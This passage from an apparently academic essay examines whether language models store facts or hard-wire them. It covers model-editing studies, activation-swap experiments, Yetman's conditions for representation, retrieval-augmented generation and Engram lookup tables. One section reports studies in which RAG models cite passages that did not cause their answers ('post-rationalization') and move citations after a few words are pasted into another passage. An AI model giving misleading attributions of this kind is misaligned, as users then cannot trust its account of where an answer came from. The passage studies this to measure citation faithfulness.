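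Budding takes this pattern as preliminary evidence of a common cause, since refitting the B circuit would likewise change all the B strings and no others. She adds that a fully systematic network would score 100 percent on both tests. But GPT-J scored only 83 percent on similar subjects before the edit, so the edit doesn't account for most of the shortfall in the last column.

The paraphrases varied less than this result suggests, because they always kept the subject's exact name. They can show that one component responds to "Eiffel Tower" in many sentences, but not that it also responds to "the tower built for the 1889 World's Fair". The score also counts an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would output something else.

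The edits also work in only one direction. After an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the model still completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" the old way, and Meng and colleagues say that changing both takes two edits. Facts learned in training have the same limit. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. When the prompt states a fact, models can usually use it in either direction. So facts in the weights behave like the converter, which can't run from sounds to letters, while more general processes can use facts in a prompt.

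### Editing in the wrong place

The case for a common cause weakened when other researchers checked where the edits worked. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J gave correctly. Many appeared to be stored outside the layers that editing methods usually changed, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Yet ROME had an average success score of 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last.

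Hase and colleagues found no relationship between how well an edit works at a layer and whether tracing picks out that layer for the fact. There should be one if edits work by replacing a fact where the model stores it. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. They also tried erasing facts, which is closer to cutting the B circuit than replacing them is, but tracing was hardly more useful for choosing a layer.

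Suppose an engineer adds a part to the string-response machine, just before the loudspeaker, that turns any opening /b/ into /v/. This one part changes the response to all 25 strings that begin with B and to no others. But the machine still has 25 separate recordings for those strings and no rule for B. The change generalises because of what the new part does, so it is not evidence of how the machine produced /b/ before.

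An edit to a language model may work in the same way. Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, and that a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. Budding cites their study as a reason for caution, because tracing may not reliably locate the common cause, which might be spread over several layers. Their suggestion seems to raise a more serious problem for her argument. She infers a common cause from the way edits generalise, but an edit that overrides the original process could generalise even without a common cause.

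Tracing does not depend on edits, and Hase and colleagues accept that it reveals something about where activations carry factual information. In many sentences, that information passes through the last token of the subject's name. Tracing shows this route, but several components could supply the information along it.

### Facts that follow from an edited fact

In 2023 Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested whether language models edited to contain a new fact also give the answers that follow from it. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. Before editing, GPT-J correctly answered about 43 percent of the test questions, which required combining several facts. After edits with a method called ROME, it reproduced about 90 percent of the new facts when asked directly, but gave the answer that followed from them on only about 8 percent of the test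 questions.

The fixed order of the layers is one likely reason a model can fail at questions that require two facts in sequence. To name the capital of the country where a landmark stands, a model needs to find the country first and then its capital. Eden Biran and colleagues reported in 2024 that models often complete the first step in earlier layers and the second in later ones. If the model finds the country too late, the layers that could have supplied the capital have already run. The researchers copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones and let the model continue from there. For up to 66 percent of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer.

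A language model may need to store the same fact in two places, because it can't return to an earlier layer the way a process reading a table can return to an entry. An early layer would hold the fact for direct questions, and a later layer would hold it for questions whose subject emerges only partway through the computation. Editing the early layer would then leave the later copy unchanged, and no single component would be a common cause of every answer that depends on the fact.

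*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) examines writing the same edit into several layers, a remedy that fits this explanation. The experiments again use GPT-J and stop at six layers because by then the edited model shows clear failures on measures of its language.

Tests on newer models also make the earlier success rates look too high. In 2025 Wanli Yang and colleagues tested editing methods on models including Llama-3 and found an average success rate of 38.5 percent, compared with the 96.8 percent that earlier tests suggested. The rates differed mainly because the earlier tests gave the model the correct beginning of each answer while checking the rest. Many edits failed when the model had to produce the whole answer itself.

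These results are compatible with models having a common cause for some facts. One may well exist within a narrow range, such as when a prompt names the Eiffel Tower and the model has to give its city. But the evidence for it is weaker than the first editing scores suggested, and that evidence doesn't extend to everything that follows from the fact.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Changing a model's activations instead of its weights can show which intermediate results it computes. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The prompt does not mention Texas, so the right answer, "Austin", requires two facts: that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas.

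The researchers trained a substitute network to imitate Claude's feed-forward layers using units that are easier to interpret, then traced how those units affect one another. Units for Dallas activated units for Texas, and the word "capital" activated units that make the names of capital cities more likely as outputs. Together, the Texas and capital units led to "Austin". The Dallas units also contributed to "Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

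The researchers then suppressed the activity for Texas in Claude itself and put in activity for California, taken from a similar question about Oakland. Claude now answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas and the weights were unchanged.

The activity for Texas is a run-time representation. Claude produces it while processing this prompt, later layers respond to it, and replacing it changes the answer as we would expect from its content. It resembles the record of the knight's position in Cummins's chess program.

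The link from Texas to Austin, by contrast, is in the weights, which are the same for every prompt. The swap left this link unchanged and made Claude use another link already in the weights, from California to Sacramento. In the terms of the earlier sections, Claude represents Texas and *executes* the rule "if the state is Texas and the question asks for its capital, say Austin". The fact that Dallas is in Texas is also in the weights. The activity for Texas is the result of applying that fact during the run, and doesn't state either fact.

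Fodor's requirement of explicit representation allows built-in steps like this one, though this step is much more specific than modus ponens. It contains a fact about one American state, and a traditional program would store that fact as an entry in its knowledge base.

The tracing method has a weakness, because the substitute network may have units that don't correspond to anything in the original. Ye and colleagues found that most features learned by networks of a related type had no close counterpart in the feed-forward layers those networks imitate. The swap is better evidence than the tracing alone, since it changed what Claude itself answered. But it covers only one kind of question in a model Anthropic released in 2024, and larger models may rely on shortcuts to a different degree.

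### Yetman's four conditions

An activation can affect an answer without qualifying as a representation, which is the point of Ramsey's job description challenge. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes that an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions. The state carries information about the feature, and the system can exploit that information. Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in matters that concern the feature, meaning that small changes in the circumstances don't spoil the behaviour. Finally, the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

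Yetman uses these conditions to argue against the view that language models are only enormous look-up tables. One of his examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without a description of the board or the rules. When they retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the possible continuations and tested it on games of every kind, 99.98 percent of its moves were still legal. A table of past games could not have covered the missing positions.

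Neel Nanda and colleagues later found activations in the same model that indicate which player holds each square. When they changed these activations to indicate that the other player held a square, the model's moves became consistent with the altered board. The board activations meet all four conditions, and the activity for Texas seems to meet them too.

But a "look-up table" in Yetman's sense can be part of the weights, so his argument isn't about whether information is stored. The string-table machine and the string-response machine are both look-up tables in this sense, although only one of them reads anything. Othello-GPT's success on new positions shows that it isn't like either machine, but leaves open whether the rules of Othello are stored or hard-wired in it.

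It is harder to say whether the link from Texas to Austin meets the conditions. Yetman allows that the state in question could be a set of weights instead of activations. He measures the information that a state *R* carries about a feature *z* by how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

*I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *z*)

Here *H*(*R*) is the uncertainty about *R*, and *H*(*R* | *z*) is the uncertainty left once we know *z*. Suppose half the prompts in a set are about places in Texas, and the activity for Texas appears for exactly those prompts. Then *H*(*R*) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Once we know whether a prompt is about Texas, no uncertainty is left, so the activity carries 1 bit of information. The weights are the same for every prompt, so their *H*(*R*) is 0 and they carry no information about which state a prompt concerns.

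The weights carry information if we compare different training histories instead of different prompts. If Texas had made Houston its capital, the training text would have been different, and so would the weights. In this comparison, the weights carry information about which city is the capital, not which state the prompt is about.

| Condition | Activity for Texas | Link from Texas to Austin |
|---|---|---|
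| **Carries information** | Yes, about the state the prompt concerns | Only across different training histories |
| **The system can exploit it** | Later layers respond to it | No part of the model reads it, though editing it can change the answer |
| **Enables robust behaviour** | Yes, for questions about places in Texas | Yes, for questions about the capital of Texas |
| **Has a causal role** | Yes, as the swap shows | Yes, if the two-step route produces the answer |

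The second condition, that the system can exploit the information, matters most here. Yetman says a system can do this if its behaviour can depend on the state in a way that fits the state's content, and he suggests testing this by altering the state. An edit that made Claude answer "Houston" would pass that test, and so would refitting the B circuit in the converter machine to say /v/. If passing the test is enough, both the link and the circuit are representations, and his conditions don't distinguish representing a rule from executing it.

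Elsewhere, though, Yetman insists on that distinction. He describes a driver who reaches a school by taking every right turn out of habit, with no belief about where right turns lead. She conforms to a rule, but she would have to represent it to act in virtue of it. To treat the model the same way, Yetman would have to require that some other process can use the state. The activity for Texas meets this stricter requirement, because several later parts of the model can respond to it, but the link to Austin does not.

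## Language models that look things up in a separate memory

Engineers can give a language model a searchable store of information, whereas nothing in the model searches its weights for a fact such as the capital of Texas. Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer, and some recent models have a large built-in table of phrases. In both designs, part of the information is separate from the processes that use it.

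### Searching before answering

Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the name *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, in 2020 for systems that fetch passages of text and give them to a language model to write from. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) used a simple version in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into passages of about 100 tokens. The system then takes four steps.

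1. **Query.** The user's question, such as "Who plays Joker in Batman: The Dark Knight?", serves as the search query. In more elaborate systems the language model writes its own queries, and may write another after it has processed the first results.
2. **Search.** A formula scores every passage against the query and returns the best five. Khan and Bhuyan used BM25, an old formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. Other systems turn the query and the passages into vectors and pick the closest.
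3. **Prompt.** The program pastes the five numbered passages into the prompt, followed by the question. Instructions at the top tell the model to answer only from the passages, to end each sentence with the number of one passage, and to reply "I don't know" if they don't contain the answer.
4. **Answer.** The model processes the prompt and produces "Heath Ledger plays the Joker in Batman: The Dark Knight [1]."

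Two processes read the stored information. The search program retrieves passages from the collection, and then the model's attention layers copy information from those passages to the position where the model is producing its answer. Both processes would also work with a collection about tax law.

Lewis and colleagues tested this by swapping the collection. They listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between the end of 2016 and the end of 2018, and asked one model who held each of them. The model named the 2016 holder 70 percent of the time with a copy of Wikipedia from 2016, and the 2018 holder 68 percent of the time with a copy from 2018. When the copy and the holder came from different years, the rates were 12 and 4 percent. The weights were the same throughout, so the differences came from the collection.

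### A table of phrases inside the model

An ordinary language model has no operation for looking up a phrase. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model processing "Diana, Princess of Wales". After two layers, the model's vector for "Wales" still corresponded to the country. After four it corresponded to a royal title, and only after six to Diana. The paper argues that the model wastes these layers rebuilding information that a lookup could supply.

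Their remedy is Engram, a lookup table that sits between a model's layers. Every language model already gets each token's first vector by looking it up in a table, and Engram does the same for short phrases. DeepSeek, the Chinese company where most of the team works, has since used the design in one of its main models. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15.

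Suppose the text so far ends in "Princess of Wales", and each word is one token. Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters. A *hash function*, a fixed piece of arithmetic, turns each of these phrases into a row number in a table. There are too many possible phrases for each to have its own row, so unrelated phrases sometimes share one. Engram therefore uses eight hash functions for each phrase length, each with its own table, because two phrases are unlikely to share a row in all eight. It joins the 16 fetched rows into one vector, **e**.

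These rows are the same in every text, although "Princess of Wales" may refer to Diana or to Catherine. A *gate* therefore weighs them against the context. From **e** the model computes two more vectors, **k** and **v**. It compares **k** with **h**, its current vector for this position, which already reflects earlier parts of the text:

α = σ(**h** · **k** / √*d*)

Here **h** and **k** are rescaled to a standard size, and *d* is how many numbers each contains. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, so 4 becomes about 0.98 and −4 about 0.02. Apart from a small step that mixes in neighbouring positions, the model then adds α**v** to its running vector. The rows pass almost unchanged if they fit the context and have almost no effect if they clash with it. In the examples Cheng and colleagues give, the gate opens at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and stock phrases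 such as "By the way".

The information in the table is stored, because the model has to fetch the rows and the hash functions would find the same rows whatever they contained. The rows can be on different hardware from the rest of the model. Because the row numbers depend only on the text, a computer can start fetching the rows before the model reaches the layer that needs them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion numbers outside the processor that ran the model, which slowed it by less than 3 percent. *Lngram* (2026) describes a variant that computes the row numbers from the model's own vectors instead of the text, so which row it reads depends on earlier processing.

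### Switching the table off

To find out what the table contributed, Cheng and colleagues suppressed only the table's output in a trained model. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept 29 to 44 percent of its original score, with the worst result on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. On reading comprehension, where the prompt contains the text that answers the question, it kept 81 to 93 percent. Guessing helps a little on reading tests that offer a choice of answers, but it can't explain this difference.

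Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its facts mainly in the table. They also warn that the model never ran without the table in training, so some of the loss may come from the disruption of removing it. The contrast with reading comprehension makes it unlikely that disruption explains the whole loss, since it should have lowered scores on both kinds of test.

A model can also answer factual questions without a table. Cheng and colleagues trained one of the same total size on the same data, and it scored 48.8 percent on TriviaQA, against 50.7 percent for the model with a table. Apparently many of a model's facts end up in the table if it has one and in its other weights if it doesn't. The same answer to a quiz question can depend on stored information in one model and hard-wired information in another, much as all four pronouncing machines produce the same sound for BAT.

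### When looking things up helps

In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added Engram tables to two existing models with 7 and 8 billion weights and tested them on biology and chemistry. The results table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of the tasks.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | With memory | Qwen3-8B | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions about lab protocols** | 46 | 53 | 60 | 60 |
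| **Putting protocol steps in order** | 22 | 22 | 39 | 43 |
| **Editing molecules as instructed** | 27 | 31 | 43 | 43 |
| **Understanding molecules** | 63 | 56 | 52 | 53 |

The largest gain, on protocol questions, may come from extra training rather than from looking things up. Bi and colleagues trained the tables on tens of thousands of examples from these fields, which the original models had not been trained on. When they gave Qwen2.5-7B similar training without a table, it scored 55 percent on the same questions.

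Bi and colleagues grouped questions by how the original model had handled them, and found that turning on the memory helped with some groups and hurt with others. In the groups based on how consistently the original model answered, the memory raised biology scores by about 2 points and lowered chemistry scores by about 4. Chemistry scores rose by 4.7 points on questions where the original model's reasoning had contained a faulty step. Some of that gain may be chance, because questions chosen for a bad first attempt tend to go better on the second. The best place for the memory also varied by task. Late layers were best for finding errors in protocols and middle layers for answering questions, while the model ordered steps best with no memory.

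Bi and colleagues then built a router that decides from features of the question whether to use the memory. On the tasks they show, it did better than a router that used the memory equally often but at random. So it matters which questions use the memory, though nobody seems to have a simple rule for picking them.

### Retrieved and ignored

A model can also keep fetching entries without using them. In *Think Twice* (2026), Vollmer describes two language models he built alone, each with a phrase table modelled on this design. The gates closed during training. Deleting the 1.77-billion-number table from the larger model changed the model's prediction error on new text by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of information), so he released both models without their tables. His training program also used a different optimiser from the one he had chosen, and he says all his conclusions about the design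 depend on that. His tables may have failed for reasons that don't apply to DeepSeek's.

Before the deletion, a log of the model's lookups would have accurately listed rows for every token, but none of its entries would have explained an answer.

A RAG system's search log shows only which passages reached the prompt. MYCIN's record of its rules could explain more because the engine had almost no other source of medical conclusions. If RULE037 had succeeded, the organism's category came from that rule. But a language model has facts in its weights as well as passages in its prompt, and the two usually agree, so the log doesn't show which one an answer came from.

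Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model asked "What is the capital of Germany?" One retrieved passage states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the first passage. It may have taken the answer from that passage, or it may have produced the answer from its weights and then cited a passage that matched, which they call *post-rationalization*. The answer is the same in both cases and the cited passage supports it, so a reader cannot tell which occurred by checking the citation.

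Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions: the passage was among those retrieved, it supports the statement, and it helped cause the statement. Most earlier evaluations had tested only the second condition. That condition is still needed alongside the third, because a passage can help cause an answer without being evidence for it. The nightlife passage, for example, might raise the probability of "Berlin" just by containing the word.

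### When the text and the weights disagree

If a passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the model's answer can show which of the two it relied on. In 2024 Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou collected more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, each with a passage that answered it. They then altered the answer in the passage, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly, multiplying numerical answers by factors from 0.1 to 10.

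When a passage contained a false answer, the six models tested, including GPT-4o, adopted it over their own correct answer more than 60 percent of the time. They did so less often when the false answer was further from the truth, and more often when they had assigned a low probability to their original answer. These models are now old, and newer ones may follow passages more or less often. But the pattern shows that facts in the weights matter even when the answer comes from the passage, because they affect which passages the model follows. By contrast, an inference engine without medical facts of its own would apply an absurd dose as readily as a plausible one.

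The two sources can also act through different components of a model. In 2023 Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick gave small models prompts that stated, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked what the capital was. They found individual *attention heads*, the separate units within an attention part, that favoured either the city in the prompt or the one learned in training. By rescaling the output of a single head, they got a model to answer with the city in the prompt 88 percent of the time. So at least in simple cases, researchers can look for the source of an answer inside the model instead of relying on the citation it prints.

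### Moving a citation with four words

Wallat and colleagues devised a way to test citations without inspecting the model's internals, and Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with a control. The model answers a question from five passages and cites one of them. The researchers then copy a few words from the answer to the end of a passage the model did not cite, and rerun the prompt. The original source is still there, so a model that cites passages for what they say should still cite it.

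In the Joker example, the model first cited an article about Heath Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the episode.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the citation moved to the doctored passage for 52 of 371 sentences (14.0 percent) on one set of Wikipedia questions. The rates were 9.1 and 14.8 percent on two other sets that used Wikipedia, and 2.9 percent on a set that used other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other groups had developed from this one by rewarding correct answers to search tasks. None did better, but the study could only have detected a change of about seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible.

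Without the control, a raw count can be badly misleading. In another version, the researchers pasted the words into a passage that the original answer already cited for a different sentence. The model had cited that passage every time without the pasted words, so adding them did not raise the rate, even though the new answer cited the passage somewhere 79 to 90 percent of the time.

Wallat and colleagues reported that up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful. That figure isn't directly comparable with the later ones because it comes from a much larger model and because, according to Khan and Bhuyan, the original test counted only answers in which the pasted words reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan found that the words appeared in 60 to 74 percent of answers even when nobody had pasted them anywhere.

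Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, which seems too strong. Their test shows that the model will sometimes cite a passage for its wording, but the first citation may still have named the passage that produced the answer. They also acknowledge that, because the doctored passage does contain the words, a model instructed to answer from the passages could cite it without breaking its instructions. The test does establish that the number in brackets is one more output of the model and, unlike MYCIN's explanations, not a record of what the system used.

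### Changing or removing the entry

A more direct test is to change or remove the entry, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer follows. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the version with removal as a formula. For a claim *c* and a document *d*, the score is

Pr(*c* | *d* present) − Pr(*c* | *d* removed)

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.95 to the claim that a certain firm closed in March when the prompt contains the firm's announcement, and 0.05 when it doesn't. The score is the difference, 0.90, so almost all of the 0.95 comes from the announcement. For the capital of Germany, the two probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.98, which gives a score of 0.01.

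A score near zero shows that the model didn't need the passage, but the model may still have used it. It may have copied "Berlin" from the passage even though its weights would otherwise have supplied the word. The score can also be near zero when two passages state the same fact, because removing either one leaves the other. In that case the researcher can remove both passages, but she can't remove the weights.

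She can instead change "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the passage. If the model now answers "Bonn", the passage controls the answer. If it still answers "Berlin", the result is harder to interpret, since the model may have ignored the passage only because the edit made it false. Neither test alone shows how the model produced its original answer, but a model that answers "Bonn" when she edits the passage and "Berlin" when she removes it has two sources for the fact.

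Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, applied the test to a phrase table. They changed only the table's rows in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with a table of this general kind. After 2,000 edits, the model gave the new answer for 99.5 percent of the edited prompts and 97.0 percent of paraphrases. Its score on questions the edits should not affect fell only from 86.8 to 85.2 percent. When they switched off the changes for one fact at a time, the new answer mostly disappeared, while switching off an equal number of unrelated changes made no difference.

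The model looks up phrases rather than facts, so two ways of stating the same fact can fetch different rows. "The employer of Alex" and "the firm that pays Alex" end in the same name but fetch different rows for their last two words. Cai and colleagues had the model write several versions of each sentence and changed the rows for all of them. A simpler method, which changed only the rows for the original sentence, did almost as well on that sentence (99.0 percent) but reached only 59.1 percent on paraphrases. With Cai and colleagues' method, about 2 percent of the test paraphrases still fetched no changed row, and these accounted for half of the failures on paraphrases.

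Editing the memory also worked better for multi-step reasoning than editing ordinary weights usually does. When the model wrote out its steps before answering, its accuracy was nearly three times that of the best rival method. Writing down an intermediate name makes the model look up that name again, so the changed rows can affect the next step. When the model had to answer immediately, the method did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

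Like edits to feed-forward layers, these edits may override a fact that the model keeps elsewhere. Switching off the changes shows that the new answer depends on the changed rows. Testing whether the old answer depended on the old rows would require removing those rows from the unedited model.

### What the reader still has built in

When a model stores facts in a table, much of the process for using them remains hard-wired, as the regress argument requires. *FactorEngram* (2026) divides a lookup memory into five operations: working out an address, fetching the entries, adjusting them to the context, converting them into a form the model can use, and adding them to its computation. The table contains no instructions for these operations. In a RAG system, ordinary code contains the search formula and the prompt layout, while the model's weights determine how it interprets a retrieved passage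 and how much the passage influences its output.

A prompt can store a rule, such as replying "I don't know" when the passages lack an answer, and anyone can rewrite that rule. But how the model applies it depends on the model's weights. Khan and Bhuyan gave their four models the same instructions and passages. On one set of questions, the original model declined to answer 30 percent of the time, and one of the models developed from it declined 42 percent.

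In this respect the language model in a RAG system resembles MYCIN's inference engine. But MYCIN's engine can't draw any conclusions without its knowledge base, while a language model can still name the capital of Germany when its collection is empty. An engineer can learn what MYCIN can conclude about bacteria by reading its rules. Reading a RAG system's whole collection isn't enough to learn what it can answer, because some of its answers may come from the model's weights.

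A phrase table is also harder to interpret and reuse than a knowledge base. Anyone can read a retrieved passage, and a physician could read RULE037 in English, but a row of an Engram table is a list of numbers with no fixed translation. Several phrases may share a row, and one fact may depend on many rows. An engineer couldn't simply put the table into another model, as van Melle put rules about a car horn into MYCIN's engine, because the original model learned to use these particular rows as training adjusted them. A WHY command could truthfully print which rows the model had fetched, but to find out what a row contributes, a researcher would have to change it or switch it off and compare the outputs, as with any other weight.
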